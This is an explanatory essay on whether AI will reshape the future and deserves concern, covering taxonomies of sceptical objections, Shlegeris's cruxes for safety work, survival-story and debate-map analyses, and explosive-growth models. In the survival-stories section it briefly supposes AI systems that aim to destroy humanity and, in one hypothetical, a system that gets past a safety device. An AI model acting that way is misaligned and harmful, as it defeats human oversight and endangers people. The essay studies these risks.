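# The premise that AI will shape the future and deserves concern, and the case for rejecting it

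## What the premise says and how it can be rejected

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems, especially future and more capable ones, from causing large-scale harm. It includes technical research on getting systems to do what their designers intend and noticing when they don't, as well as policy, from a company's internal rules to national law. Nearly all of this work assumes that AI will change the world greatly and that this is a reason for concern now, though people in the field often leave this premise unstated. The premise comes before any argument about how AI might go wrong, so someone who rejects it won't get as far as asking, for example, whether people could switch off a dangerous AI system.

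Part of the disagreement is obscured by the field's vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Economists use a similar standard, which *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives as mastery of every form of cognitive work open to humans, including tasks that don't exist yet. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used "transformative AI" for future AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AGI is therefore defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, a distinction spelled out in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry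 on a discussion forum. Either can occur without the other. Regulation might hold back a system able to do every office job for decades, while a narrower system that was only good at chemistry might transform industry.

The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a very high bar, which readers tend to underestimate. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". The bar is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it "far from obvious" what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative while one is thinking of a change like the smartphone and the other of a change like the end of farming as most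 people's occupation.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A lot of writing on AI safety is about this risk, but the premise doesn't require it. A person can think that AI will change the world and needs watching, and still find extinction far-fetched.

### From impact to concern

The premise joins two claims. The impact claim is that AI will change the future greatly, for good or ill. The concern claim is that this change gives people reason to worry and to act now. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, though it's easy to assume it does. Electricity greatly changed how people live, but hardly anyone thinks the natural philosophers of 1750 should have worried about it.

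AI's effect on the future deserves concern only if four conditions hold: the effect is large, it comes soon enough to matter, it could go well or badly, and action now can foreseeably and lastingly change the outcome.

The size condition restates the claim that AI will have a large impact. Electric light and electric motors easily meet this condition, but the electric toothbrush does not. The size of a future technology's effects is uncertain, so people have to judge how likely a very large effect is, and a modest chance of an enormous one may be enough.

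In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. A problem can therefore be "soon enough to matter" without being soon. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start work at once, because nobody could say in advance how long the countermeasures would take. By the same test, an electrical experimenter in 1750 lost nothing by waiting to work on safety. The first public power stations were well over a century away, and engineers took far less than a century to develop fuses and insulated wiring, which they needed real circuits to do.

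The outcome also has to be open. If a large change will turn out well whatever anyone does, people have reason to look forward to it and no reason to worry. Early electrification in the 1880s killed linemen and burned down houses, but engineers fixed those faults, and it's hard to imagine how electrification as a whole could have become a catastrophe. Nuclear fission, by contrast, made both power stations and bombs possible.

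Leverage is the condition that people most often forget. It requires that a choice have lasting effects, that the people choosing can tell the better option from the worse, and that the difference matters. Someone in 1882 who cared deeply about the future of electricity would have had trouble finding anything to do whose good effects were still visible today. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, extends this point to the steam engine, the wheel and steel. Some early choices did last. Japan's grid still runs at 50 hertz in the east and 60 in the west because utilities there bought German and American generators in the 1890s. But the choice of frequency was a rather minor one, and the buyers could hardly have known which frequency later generations would prefer.

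The claim that AI deserves concern has a weak form, that somebody ought to be working on the problem, and a strong form, that AI ought to take priority over other things the same people could spend the same money on. The four conditions together support only the weak form. The strong form also requires comparing AI with problems such as pandemics, poverty or climate change, and a fair number of disputes that seem to be about AI are really about that comparison.

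Both claims are older than the field. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In another warning that year, quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he asked "then where should we be?" and admitted that the prospect could cause anxiety, even if people kept the power to turn the machines off. Neither warning proposed a programme of work. The statistician I. J. Good went further. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He argued that it would design still better machines in an "intelligence explosion", and would be the last invention people need make provided that it was "docile enough" to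 let them keep control. Retellings usually drop both the opening and the proviso, as Gizmodo points out. By 1970 Good had put most of the argument into one sentence, which Muehlhauser (2012) reprints in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He wrote that even a slim chance of an early arrival made it "not too early to entertain the possibility", because the consequences, welcome or not, would be so vast. He wanted an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980, which assumes that people can influence the outcome. He had also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before 2000, a forecast that Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website, lists among the failures. The wrong date doesn't refute his argument, which needed only a slim chance of an early arrival, but it does show how far ahead of the event a careful person can start worrying.

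### Denial and deflection

Russell, who accepts the premise, has described what happens when a speaker first puts the risk to a technical audience. His account survives at length as a quotation in Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Some listeners answer with denial: this can't be a real problem, for one reason or another. Others answer with deflection. They grant that the problem is real and say that people shouldn't try to solve it, because it has no solution, or because other things matter more, or because it's better not to bring it up. (Russell also mentions listeners who propose an instant fix, but they have accepted the premise and are arguing about what to do next.)

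Denial in this sense includes more than rejecting the impact claim. Russell's article cites a report from the AI100 project that does reject it, finding superhuman robots neither on the horizon nor "probably even possible". But a person can also expect AI to change everything and deny that it could go badly. Russell cites the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who trusts the safety culture of advanced societies to remove any serious risk.

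The boundary between denial and deflection is blurry when the objection is about timing. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worry about superintelligent machines to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell discusses the remark in an article about "various forms of denial". But a person who says "perhaps one day, but there is nothing to do about it now" has granted that the problem may be real, and by Russell's own definition that looks more like deflection.

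The labels also come from one side of the dispute. In Russell's wording, people who deflect think there are more important things to focus on than "the end of civilization", which hardly anyone would say of themselves. A person who puts malaria ahead of AI is weighing malaria against some probability of catastrophe, perhaps a tiny one, and the two sides disagree about how large that probability is. The distinction is useful for sorting the arguments, but not for judging which of them are bad.

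### "Other priorities" as a family of objections

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made what he believed was the first taxonomy of objections to AI risk. He sorted more than thirty of them under six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The five objections under "priorities" rest on quite different beliefs, though they are easy to mistake for a single objection, that people have better things to do.

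One objection is that superintelligent machines are too far off, perhaps by hundreds of years, so effort spent on them now is wasted. Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop, and that the machines could arrive earlier. Another objection is that if "takeoff", the passage from the first AGI to a machine far beyond human ability, is soft (gradual), there will be years to prepare. His reply is slightly inconsistent, because he calls a fast takeoff likely, then grants that nobody knows the speed and argues for preparing for the worst case. A third objection is that there is no obvious path from current AI to AGI. He concedes that this may be right, but answers that safety work needs all the time it can get. In 2021 he added that systems were still improving with more computing power. All three objections are about time, and his replies assume that early preparation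 will be useful later. This assumption is the leverage condition, which needs a separate argument.

The remaining two objections are about priority. The first is that climate change, pandemics or social injustice should come before AI. Yampolskiy answers that a safe superintelligence might solve those problems too, and that AGI will probably arrive before the worst of the climate damage. His answer depends on accepting both the impact claim and the early arrival of AGI. The second objection is that the present harms of AI, such as biased algorithms, should take precedence over systems that don't exist. He likens it to the first and gives it no separate reply.

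People who object to apocalyptic forecasts about AI often agree that AI deserves concern. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, sides with those who point to racist policing and to hiring software that marks down résumés with feminine-coded wording. It objects to apocalyptic forecasts because they distract from such problems and weaken the momentum for guardrails. This is a disagreement about which AI risks to work on.

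Some objections under Yampolskiy's other headings also bear on the premise. "Superintelligence is Impossible" (technical) disputes the claim about size. "Superintelligence is Benevolence" (ethical) and "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically" (miscellaneous) both dispute the claim that things will go badly. "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" and "AI Can't be Safe" dispute the claim about leverage. Yampolskiy answers the former by noting that researchers, himself included, have published a good deal of safety work. This shows that people can write such papers, but not yet that the papers will help. Many of the technical objections, such as the proposal to turn the machine off, belong to a stage of the argument after the premise.

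Yampolskiy opposes the sceptics he classifies. He attributes their scepticism to causes ranging from unfamiliarity with the literature to financial interest, and suggests ways to reduce their number. His term "AI risk denial" borrows from the debate over climate change, and he defines it as doubt "that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". That consensus is open to dispute. He places it "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and his evidence is open letters and industry coalitions, but people mostly join the AI safety community because they already accept the premise. He also reports that a 2009 panel of the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control.

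He concedes that only those who deny the risks of existing systems are simply deniers. For future systems, he writes, "skepticism" is a reasonable label, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. By that standard, people who put present harms first are very far from denial. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, draw the line elsewhere. They say denialists dismiss the dangers, while sceptics accept that there are some but doubt their extent. They still treat the sceptics as mistaken, sorting their arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved".

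The table shows how the main ways of rejecting the premise relate to the claims and conditions above. People often hold more than one of these positions.

| Position | What its holders deny | In Russell's terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects will be modest | The impact claim itself (size) | Denial |
| AI's effects will be large but slow | Timing, and often that things could go badly, since people will have time to adjust | Either |
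| It is too early to act | Timing or leverage | Deflection by his definition, though he discusses it with denial |
| Nobody can do anything about it | Leverage | Deflection |
| AI's present harms come first | That future systems should get attention ahead of present ones; some also deny size | Deflection, sometimes denial |
| Other problems come first | The strong form of the concern claim | Deflection |
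| Growth and national strength come first | The strong form of the concern claim, and often that things could go badly | Either |

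## How work on AI safety depends on the premise

The short case for working on AI safety is that very powerful AI would make the world very different, and nobody knows how to get such a system to do what people want, so someone should find out how. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris (2020) recalled finding this argument compelling at about fifteen and only later noticing how much it left out. For example, it left out any estimate of when such AI would arrive. If AI were 500 years away and whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer) were 20 years away, nobody ought to be working on AI safety.

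Buck Shlegeris was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, and he was speaking to a student club at Stanford. He tried to write down every step between the premise and his own job, including the steps he could support only with a question mark. He ended up with five cruxes, meaning claims that would have changed his choice of work if he had stopped believing them:

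- AGI would be a big deal if it arrived in a world like the present one.
- It is plausibly fairly soon, which he took to mean within 50 years, and it is the next big deal.
- People can do good by thinking ahead about it.
- If researchers find good solutions, the people building AGI will use them.
- His own research is of the useful kind.

The claim that AGI would be a big deal is the same as the size condition. The cruxes about thinking ahead and about use split leverage into two requirements, that a solution exists and that the people building AGI adopt it. Shlegeris did not make whether the outcome is open a separate crux, and only remarked that the difference AGI makes "could be really good, or really bad".

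Shlegeris used "big deal" to mean an event that makes it pointless to have concrete plans for the time after it. He explained that if he knew aliens would invade in a year, all his five-year plans would be bad. A change as large as the industrial revolution could fail this test if it came slowly enough. The industrial revolution itself took several generations, and an English farmer in 1780 could sensibly plan what to leave his children.

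### The price of an hour of machine labour

The definition of AGI doesn't specify what such a machine costs to run. Shlegeris suggested imagining one about as clever as an average person and asking how different the world would be at various prices. At $500,000 an hour, the world would hardly change, because nobody would pay that much for average work. At $100 an hour, the machine costs about as much as a well-trained office worker in a rich country, and "life gets pretty interesting". He called $1 an hour "just absurd". At that price, an employer could buy a hundred hours of machine work for the cost of one hour of the office worker's time.

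He also proposed a starting price of $10,000 an hour that halves every 18 months. The price would take about ten years to reach $100 and twenty to reach $1, so a laboratory could build AGI a decade before most people noticed much difference. Shlegeris expected the price to fall faster. He cited a private estimate of about $6 an hour for renting as much computing power as a human brain uses, though he admitted the figure was very uncertain. He also thought training AGI would cost far more than running it, so a machine too expensive to run would probably be too expensive to build.

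Someone can therefore accept that AGI is possible but reject the impact claim because they expect AGI to stay expensive. The exercise also covers only intellectual labour. A machine that designs bridges for $1 an hour doesn't pour the concrete or get planning permission, and economic models of rapid growth depend largely on how much such tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

### From a big deal to a job

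Shlegeris chose 50 years because he thought it was really hard to do research that improves a single event further off than that. He said he would rethink his life plans if he learned that AGI couldn't come sooner, and he put the chance that it would at about 70%. One of his supporting arguments was Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year of trying to build AGI as a draw from an urn with an unknown share of winning balls. After 60 years without a win, he said, the rule gives around a 40% chance of a win in the next 50. A commenter pointed out that the rule gives the same odds to the theory that *Psycho*, released in 1960, is a still-unnoticed plot to hypnotise its viewers.

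AGI also had to arrive before anything else that would wreck long-range plans. Shlegeris thought biological risks were the most likely alternative, followed by stable dictatorships, war between major powers and whole-brain emulation. He thought AGI was more likely to come before engineered plagues than after them, mainly because many very able people are trying to build intelligent machines and hardly any are trying to kill everyone.

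Shlegeris called the claim that thinking ahead helps "kind of sketchy", since he thought problems tend to get solved anyway. For example, nobody needs to campaign for enough food on the first crewed flight to Mars, because the crew does not want to starve. A commenter replied that the Mars problem is obvious, that everyone involved has an incentive to fix it, and that they can still fix it once they notice it. The commenter doubted that all three conditions hold for AGI. Shlegeris's reason for starting early was mostly an analogy with secure software, which is much easier to build when its designers think about security from the beginning.

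A solution is no use if nobody adopts it. Shlegeris thought it more likely than not that AGI's builders would choose an aligned design, one whose goals fit what people want, if it cost only 10% more and they could understand the case for it in a day. He was much more worried about a case where the aligned design cost $100 billion and a subtly misaligned one cost $10 billion. When a student objected that software companies praise security and then neglect it, he agreed and said "that's how we might all die".

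His final figures were 95% that AGI would be a big deal, 60% that it is coming soon and will be the next big deal, 70% that thinking ahead helps, 70% that the people building AGI would use good solutions, and 50% that his research was the right kind. He gave each figure on the assumption that the earlier claims were true. Their product is about 14%, somewhat lower than one would expect from his enthusiasm for the work.

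### What the multiplication can hide

Take invented figures for a slightly less confident person, in the same order:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

If this person comes to think that AI will be an ordinary technology and lowers the 0.9 to 0.1, the product falls to about 0.013, even if they change their mind about nothing else. Cutting any of the five figures to a ninth of its size would have the same effect, but the other four are estimated on the assumption that AGI would be a big deal. Someone who rejects that assumption can agree with AI safety researchers about everything later in the chain and still see little reason to join them.

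The product could be wrong, because the steps may depend on one another in ways that people overlook when they pick the numbers. Suppose that today's researchers are equally likely to have the right or the wrong picture of AGI. With the right picture, there is a 0.9 chance that thinking ahead helps, a 0.9 chance that builders use the solutions and a 0.9 chance that the research is the useful kind. With the wrong picture, each chance is 0.3. Each chance then averages 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives about 0.22. The correct answer is about 0.38, the average of 0.729 and 0.027. Multiplication gives this answer if each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The estimates are then 0.6, 0.75 and 0.84, which rise because each success is evidence that the researchers had the right picture. Shlegeris said that every time he did the exercise, he got confused about whether to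 condition in this way.

A chain can also omit other routes to the same conclusion. Another commenter on Shlegeris's talk named three: research done now trains people who can do better work later, earns the field credibility with the companies that build AI, and helps people see which systems are risky. If the research in the example has a separate 0.3 chance of being useful through the people it trains, the estimate rises from 0.11 to about 0.24. For the person who put 0.1 on AGI being a big deal, it rises only to about 0.03, because the additional route also requires AGI to matter. The commenter made the same distinction, writing that the claims about size and timing were cruxes for them, but thinking ahead, adoption and the quality of the research were not.

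The 14% is also ambiguous. It could be the chance that Shlegeris's work saves the world or the chance that he would choose the same job again in hindsight, and these are very different numbers. He admitted that the value of thinking ahead is a weighting, not a probability. One reader put the chance of any one person's work producing a good outcome below 1% and still thought the work worthwhile because so much was at stake. Another would have kept perhaps 20 or 30 people on the problem if the chance of transformative AI within 50 years were only 2%. Someone who thinks the premise is improbable can therefore support a small field but would have trouble justifying a large one.

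### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a shorter argument with two claims: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The philosophers call a system extremely powerful if it is capable of threatening humanity's survival. They use "destroy" loosely, to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

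If humanity survives for the next few thousand years, one of the two claims must be false. The paper describes four ways this could happen. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist but don't have the goal of destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some do have that goal, and people reliably detect them and switch them off.

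Only the technical plateau comes close to rejecting the impact claim, but it doesn't fully reject it, because an AI too weak to endanger humanity could still change the world as much as electricity did. Someone who doubts superintelligence also needn't expect a technical plateau, since millions of human-level systems in charge of economies and weapons might be extremely powerful in the paper's sense.

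In the cultural plateau, people ban the development of extremely powerful AI because they expect that it would otherwise be built. The paper's usual route to a ban requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous and then to overcome their rivalry. People who count on a ban accept both the impact claim and the concern claim. People who expect alignment or oversight to work accept that AI will become extremely powerful and reject only the claim that it will then destroy humanity. Some of them may expect success without much effort, and so accept the impact claim but reject the concern claim.

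These stories also favour different kinds of work, according to Cappelen and colleagues. If technical barriers halt AI progress, safety researchers should turn to less dramatic harms, such as faulty systems and misinformation. The alignment story favours research on AI systems' goals, and perhaps also treating the systems well enough that they have no reason for conflict with people. The oversight story favours tools for detecting and disabling dangerous systems. The ban story is stranger, because the most likely trigger for a ban is an accident. The philosophers imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They conclude that some safety work should prepare to turn an accident into a ban, not that people should let accidents happen.

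To estimate the danger, they multiply the chances that each story fails, supposing that the ones before it have failed too. A pessimist who gives every story a 10% chance gets a 66% chance of destruction. A "moderate optimist" who gives each 50% gets 6.25%, and a "strong optimist" who gives each 90% gets one in ten thousand. The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper says that the two differ by this factor over the chance of survival, which is a slip, since the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.)

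The main use of the method is to show how much confidence a low estimate of the chance of destruction requires. Someone who gives an 80% chance to a plateau of either kind must also put the chance of surviving extremely powerful AI above 75% to get the chance of destruction below 5%. To reach the same figure, someone who gives alignment and oversight no chance of working would have to be more than 95% sure of a plateau. Rejecting the impact claim is therefore enough to settle the matter only for someone who is very sure the claim is false.

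In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates warns that people have poor intuitions about such products. When they are unsure about several conditional probabilities, a single low one makes the whole product low, so low-risk worlds are more common than they expect. Suppose a separate coin toss for each of the four stories decides whether the pessimist or the strong optimist is right about it. The chance of destruction is under 1% in eleven of the sixteen possible results, but the average over all sixteen is 6.25%, and the average is what matters to someone deciding whether to act. If a single toss decided which of them was right about all four stories, the average would be about 33%.

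If Shlegeris left out a way for research to help, his 14% is too low, whereas if Cappelen and colleagues left out a way to survive, their figures for destruction are too high. They acknowledge that one could add a category for other survival stories, but see no obvious reason why doing so would vindicate the strong optimist.

Their span of a few thousand years also makes it easier to grant that AI will become extremely powerful, because it leaves plenty of time even for slow progress. In *will ai actually destroy humanity*, a debate recorded at a conference in June 2026, Shapira opens with the much stronger claim that godlike superintelligence is coming soon. He adds that nobody will align the earliest such systems, and that even a world of aligned ones would settle into a lethal equilibrium. A person who expects AI to take 300 years to become dangerous rejects Shapira's first premise but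 has no reason yet to reject the argument about survival.

### A map of the debate

In 2026 Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues at AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects, tried to put all such disagreements into one diagram. *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an interactive tree in which users enter their own probabilities. The team wanted a structure that people on both sides could accept, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, to Yampolskiy, who puts it above 99.99%.

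The user picks a danger, such as an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree then divides possible worlds by whether AI makes the danger more likely. It subdivides the worlds where AI does by whether most of the danger comes from one system or several. Where it comes from one, the tree separates systems that have an internal model of the danger from those that don't, such as a simple missile detector authorized to retaliate. Finally, it separates systems that predict the danger they cause from systems that cause it by mistake.

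At the top of the tree the calculation is a weighted average:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI-driven) × P(catastrophe, if AI-driven) + P(not AI-driven) × P(catastrophe, if not AI-driven)

Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in AI-driven worlds and 1% in the others. One gives AI-driven worlds a probability of 0.8 and gets 8.2% overall. The other gives them 0.1 and gets 1.9%. If new evidence about misaligned systems then persuades both to raise the 10% to 30%, the first person's total rises by 16 percentage points and the second's by only 2. The website does this sort of calculation automatically and shows which changes of mind would move a person's total the most. It also compares two people's trees to find their largest cruxes. (Agreeing about one branch can drive the totals further apart, if it happens to be the only branch on which the more worried person was the more hopeful.)

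The map therefore includes only part of the premise. People who think AI will hardly matter and people who think it will rescue humanity from its other dangers both belong on the "not AI-driven" side, although only the first group rejects the impact claim. Timing is a setting, since the user can change the period. Leverage doesn't appear because the map is for estimating a danger, not for deciding what to do about it. One reader of Herrington and colleagues complained that the map has no branch for how fast AI develops, how well current alignment methods will work, or whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another thought the branches about what an AI knows and expects were irrelevant.

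A member of the same project had a deeper objection. *are we locked into p doom* describes an earlier version of the team's tree, which started from "Dangerous AI occurs" and divided the danger into the AI's own abilities, with a dozen subdivisions, and its surroundings, with two. The author came to think the surroundings had been neglected and built an alternative that starts from them. In that version, doom requires that dangerous conditions in the world can change, that AI is strong enough to change them, and that they worsen faster than people can correct them. Recommendation algorithms that erode trust already count as harmful AI under this definition. The alternative doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require a form of the impact claim, that AI makes things worse faster than they were already getting worse.

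The whole debate may be too complex for a tidy diagram. In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz collected the questions on which people disagree about losing control of AGI and concluded that "there is no compact central disagreement". Other people dispute many parts of the claim to which Shlegeris gave 95%. The list includes "Is intelligence a big deal?" as an open question, with many further questions under it, such as whether extra intelligence stops being much use somewhere around the human level and whether a corporation already counts as a superintelligence.

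### What remains if a condition fails

People in AI safety would still have work to do if the premise were rejected. The table covers each of the four conditions for concern separately, assuming that the other three hold as far as they can.

| Condition that fails | What the world is then like | What remains worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is large | AI is one more useful technology | Ordinary product safety: testing, liability for faulty systems, work against fraud and misinformation |
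| It comes soon enough to matter | AI changes everything, but long after today's research has gone stale | Later action: saving money, following progress, keeping a few people who know the subject |
| It could go well or badly | The change goes well whatever anyone does | Adaptation: retraining, support for people who lose their jobs, sharing out the gains |
| Action now can foreseeably and lastingly change the outcome | The change could go either way, but nobody can yet steer it | Watching for a time when steering becomes possible, and general preparations such as better crisis planning |

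These failures affect some kinds of AI safety work more than others. Testing whether a medical system gives wrong doses is worth doing in every row of the table. Research on how to control a machine far beyond human ability is worth doing only if all four conditions are reasonably likely to hold. Someone who doubts the premise may therefore have no objection to much of what companies and governments call AI safety.

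### Even an AI-dominated future leaves the choice of work open

A person can accept the premise in full without being committed to any of the field's usual projects. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding (2022) wrote that people who want to prevent bad outcomes from AI sometimes jump from "the future will be dominated by AI" to the view that the best response is technical research for a sudden takeoff. He argued that this view needs several further claims, which people tend to assume without noticing, though he didn't call the view itself unreasonable.

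The premise that AI will shape the future covers very different outcomes. The dominant AI might be learning software, emulated brains, or people who have gradually replaced or improved so much of their brains that their intelligence counts as mostly artificial. It might dominate as an elected government does, or hold power limited only by physics.

Even if AI comes to dominate, the change could take many decades or even centuries. Vinding thought a sudden change quite unlikely, citing trends in computer hardware and economic growth. Some people would prepare for a sudden change anyway, because they think more is at stake in it. Vinding answered that a slow change could also fix a society's values permanently, and that people might have a better chance of influencing it for the good.

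Rapid progress needn't concentrate power in one system, because many systems could grow quickly together. One system is easier to influence than thousands, but a researcher preparing for a single dominant system would have to pick the right one in advance and could easily pick wrong. Laws, institutions and shared values, by contrast, might affect many systems at once.

Vinding therefore recommends two other kinds of work alongside technical research and AI governance. One is building up flexible resources for later, such as money and a larger movement. The other is improving the setting in which AI will develop, including diplomatic relations and the quality of public institutions.

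He shows that these options exist, but not that they are better, and each must also meet the conditions for concern. Saved money helps only if AI comes slowly enough for people to spend it well. Improving institutions helps only if the improvements last until AI dominates and people can tell in advance which changes will be improvements. Over centuries, that is at least as hard as predicting which technical research will be useful.

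## The case that AI will reshape the future and calls for concern now

People who accept the premise usually argue first that AI will shape the future. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that AI could replace people in the most valuable kinds of work, that this could transform society as farming and industry did, and that the change could be extremely fast. It then argues for concern because such a change would bring severe dangers, some of them existential, and more people could usefully work on them.

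### Copying a worker

Cash machines took over one of a bank teller's tasks, and tellers moved on to others. 80,000 Hours imagines a cash machine that also manages the bank's computers, gives customers financial advice and contributes to company strategy, all for less than the staff cost. The bank would then have no other work for its tellers, and if the same system could do equivalent work for research laboratories and newspapers, they would have trouble finding jobs elsewhere too. Earlier automation always left people some work that machines couldn't do, including new work that the machines created, but a system able to do almost any intellectual task could do that new work as well.

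Each human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but once a company has trained an AI engineer, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows. 80,000 Hours cites estimates ranging from thousands of copies to hundreds of millions. Until now, the number of people has limited how many ideas a society could produce and carry out. An AI workforce that grew as fast as companies could buy chips wouldn't have that limit.

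The price of machine labour matters as much as the number of copies, as Shlegeris's exercise showed. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, reckoned that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years, a fall that would take about ten years at the rate Shlegeris imagined. (This applies to work that models can already do. The newest and ablest models usually cost more.)

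### Research that speeds up research

Cheap AI labour matters most if it can do research, because research can make the labour cheaper and better again. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) try to estimate how large this effect could be. They measure AI research effort by multiplying the effective computing power used to train a model, which was growing about tenfold a year when they wrote, by the computing power available to run it, which was growing 2.5-fold. The product grows 25-fold a year, or by 2,400%, which they describe as 600 times faster than the growth in human research effort, about 4% a year.

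That comparison slightly overstates the gap. Measured in doublings, AI effort still grows about 80 times faster than human effort. The estimate also assumes that a model trained with ten times the effective computing power contributes ten times as much research, which is far from certain.

AI research effort started from a low base, so its growth hardly affects the world's total research effort until it gets close to the amount humans contribute. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it will probably reach that point within twenty years and could reach it within ten. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, even though companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and AI doesn't improve its own software in a self-sustaining way.

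A self-sustaining loop would make progress much faster still, but most inventions that help researchers don't start one. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, presumably helped Xerox's engineers design better copiers, but the effect ended almost at once. For AI progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of this at roughly even.

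Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the easy discoveries come first. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. The ten-million-fold rise in their conservative scenario would be enough for more than three centuries of progress.

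These figures don't account for the large share of research time spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could plan experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Mathematics and computer science could also advance quickly while drug trials stayed slow. Even after allowing a further tenfold margin for physical limits, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

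They are less confident in a footnote, which sketches a model they credit to Phil Trammell. In it, a growing share of the remaining research has to wait for experiments that can't be run in parallel. The ten-million-fold increase then produces technological growth of about 20% a year, while fitting a century of progress into a decade requires about 15%. They admit that this is "close enough that the case no longer seems clear", especially since the model leaves out the growing difficulty of discoveries. This is probably the most serious doubt about their central estimate, and a reader of the main text could easily miss it.

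### A growth model of full automation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask what standard economic models predict if AI can do the work that people do. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate. Their simplest model starts with an equation for output:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, K is the stock of capital, such as factories and computers, and A is the level of technology. The equation has no separate term for human labour, because machines can do all the work and count as capital. The exponent β determines how much output grows when an economy adds capital without improving its technology. If β is 1, doubling the number of factories and robots doubles output. If land or some other input that investment can't increase becomes scarce, β is below 1.

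Technology improves as people or machines invest in research:

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ ÷ A^φ

I is research investment. When λ is below 1, doubling investment less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate some work. When φ is positive, discoveries get harder as technology advances.

Suppose that output rises by 10%, and that fixed shares of it go into capital and research. The additional capital raises output by roughly 10 × β per cent. The additional research eventually raises the level of technology, and therefore output, by roughly 10 × λ/φ per cent. Together they add more than the original 10% if

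λ/φ + β > 1

When this condition holds, each round of growth leads to a larger one. Otherwise, each round is smaller than the last, and growth gradually stops unless something else sustains it. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ from research on the US economy, so β only has to be above 0.68. The original 10% leads to a further 12.2% if β is 0.9, and 9.2% if β is 0.6.

Today's economy doesn't meet the condition, because it needs human workers and investment can't produce more of them. In another of their models, Erdil and Besiroglu give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital and brings the sum to at most 0.62. The prediction of fast growth therefore depends on the assumption that AI can replace human labour across essentially all tasks, so that an economy can buy more of everything it needs.

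The model's growth is hyperbolic, meaning each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes 80% as long, the second takes eight years, the third takes 6.4, and output becomes infinite after about fifty years. No real economy can do that, so the model must stop applying at some point, but nothing in it determines when.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth doesn't require better technology. If technology stops improving and AI workers are cheap enough, an economy can grow by building more of them. They estimate that hardware equivalent to a human brain costs about $15,000, provided that software becomes as efficient as the brain. At that price, growth passes 30% a year if the economy saves and invests at least 20% of its output, which rich countries have often done. At $50,000 per worker, the economy would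 have to save and invest about 46%.

After reviewing nine objections, "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. That estimate is rather modest given the paper's view that most growth models favour explosive growth. The paper also warns against confidence in its conclusion, which relies on applying the models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

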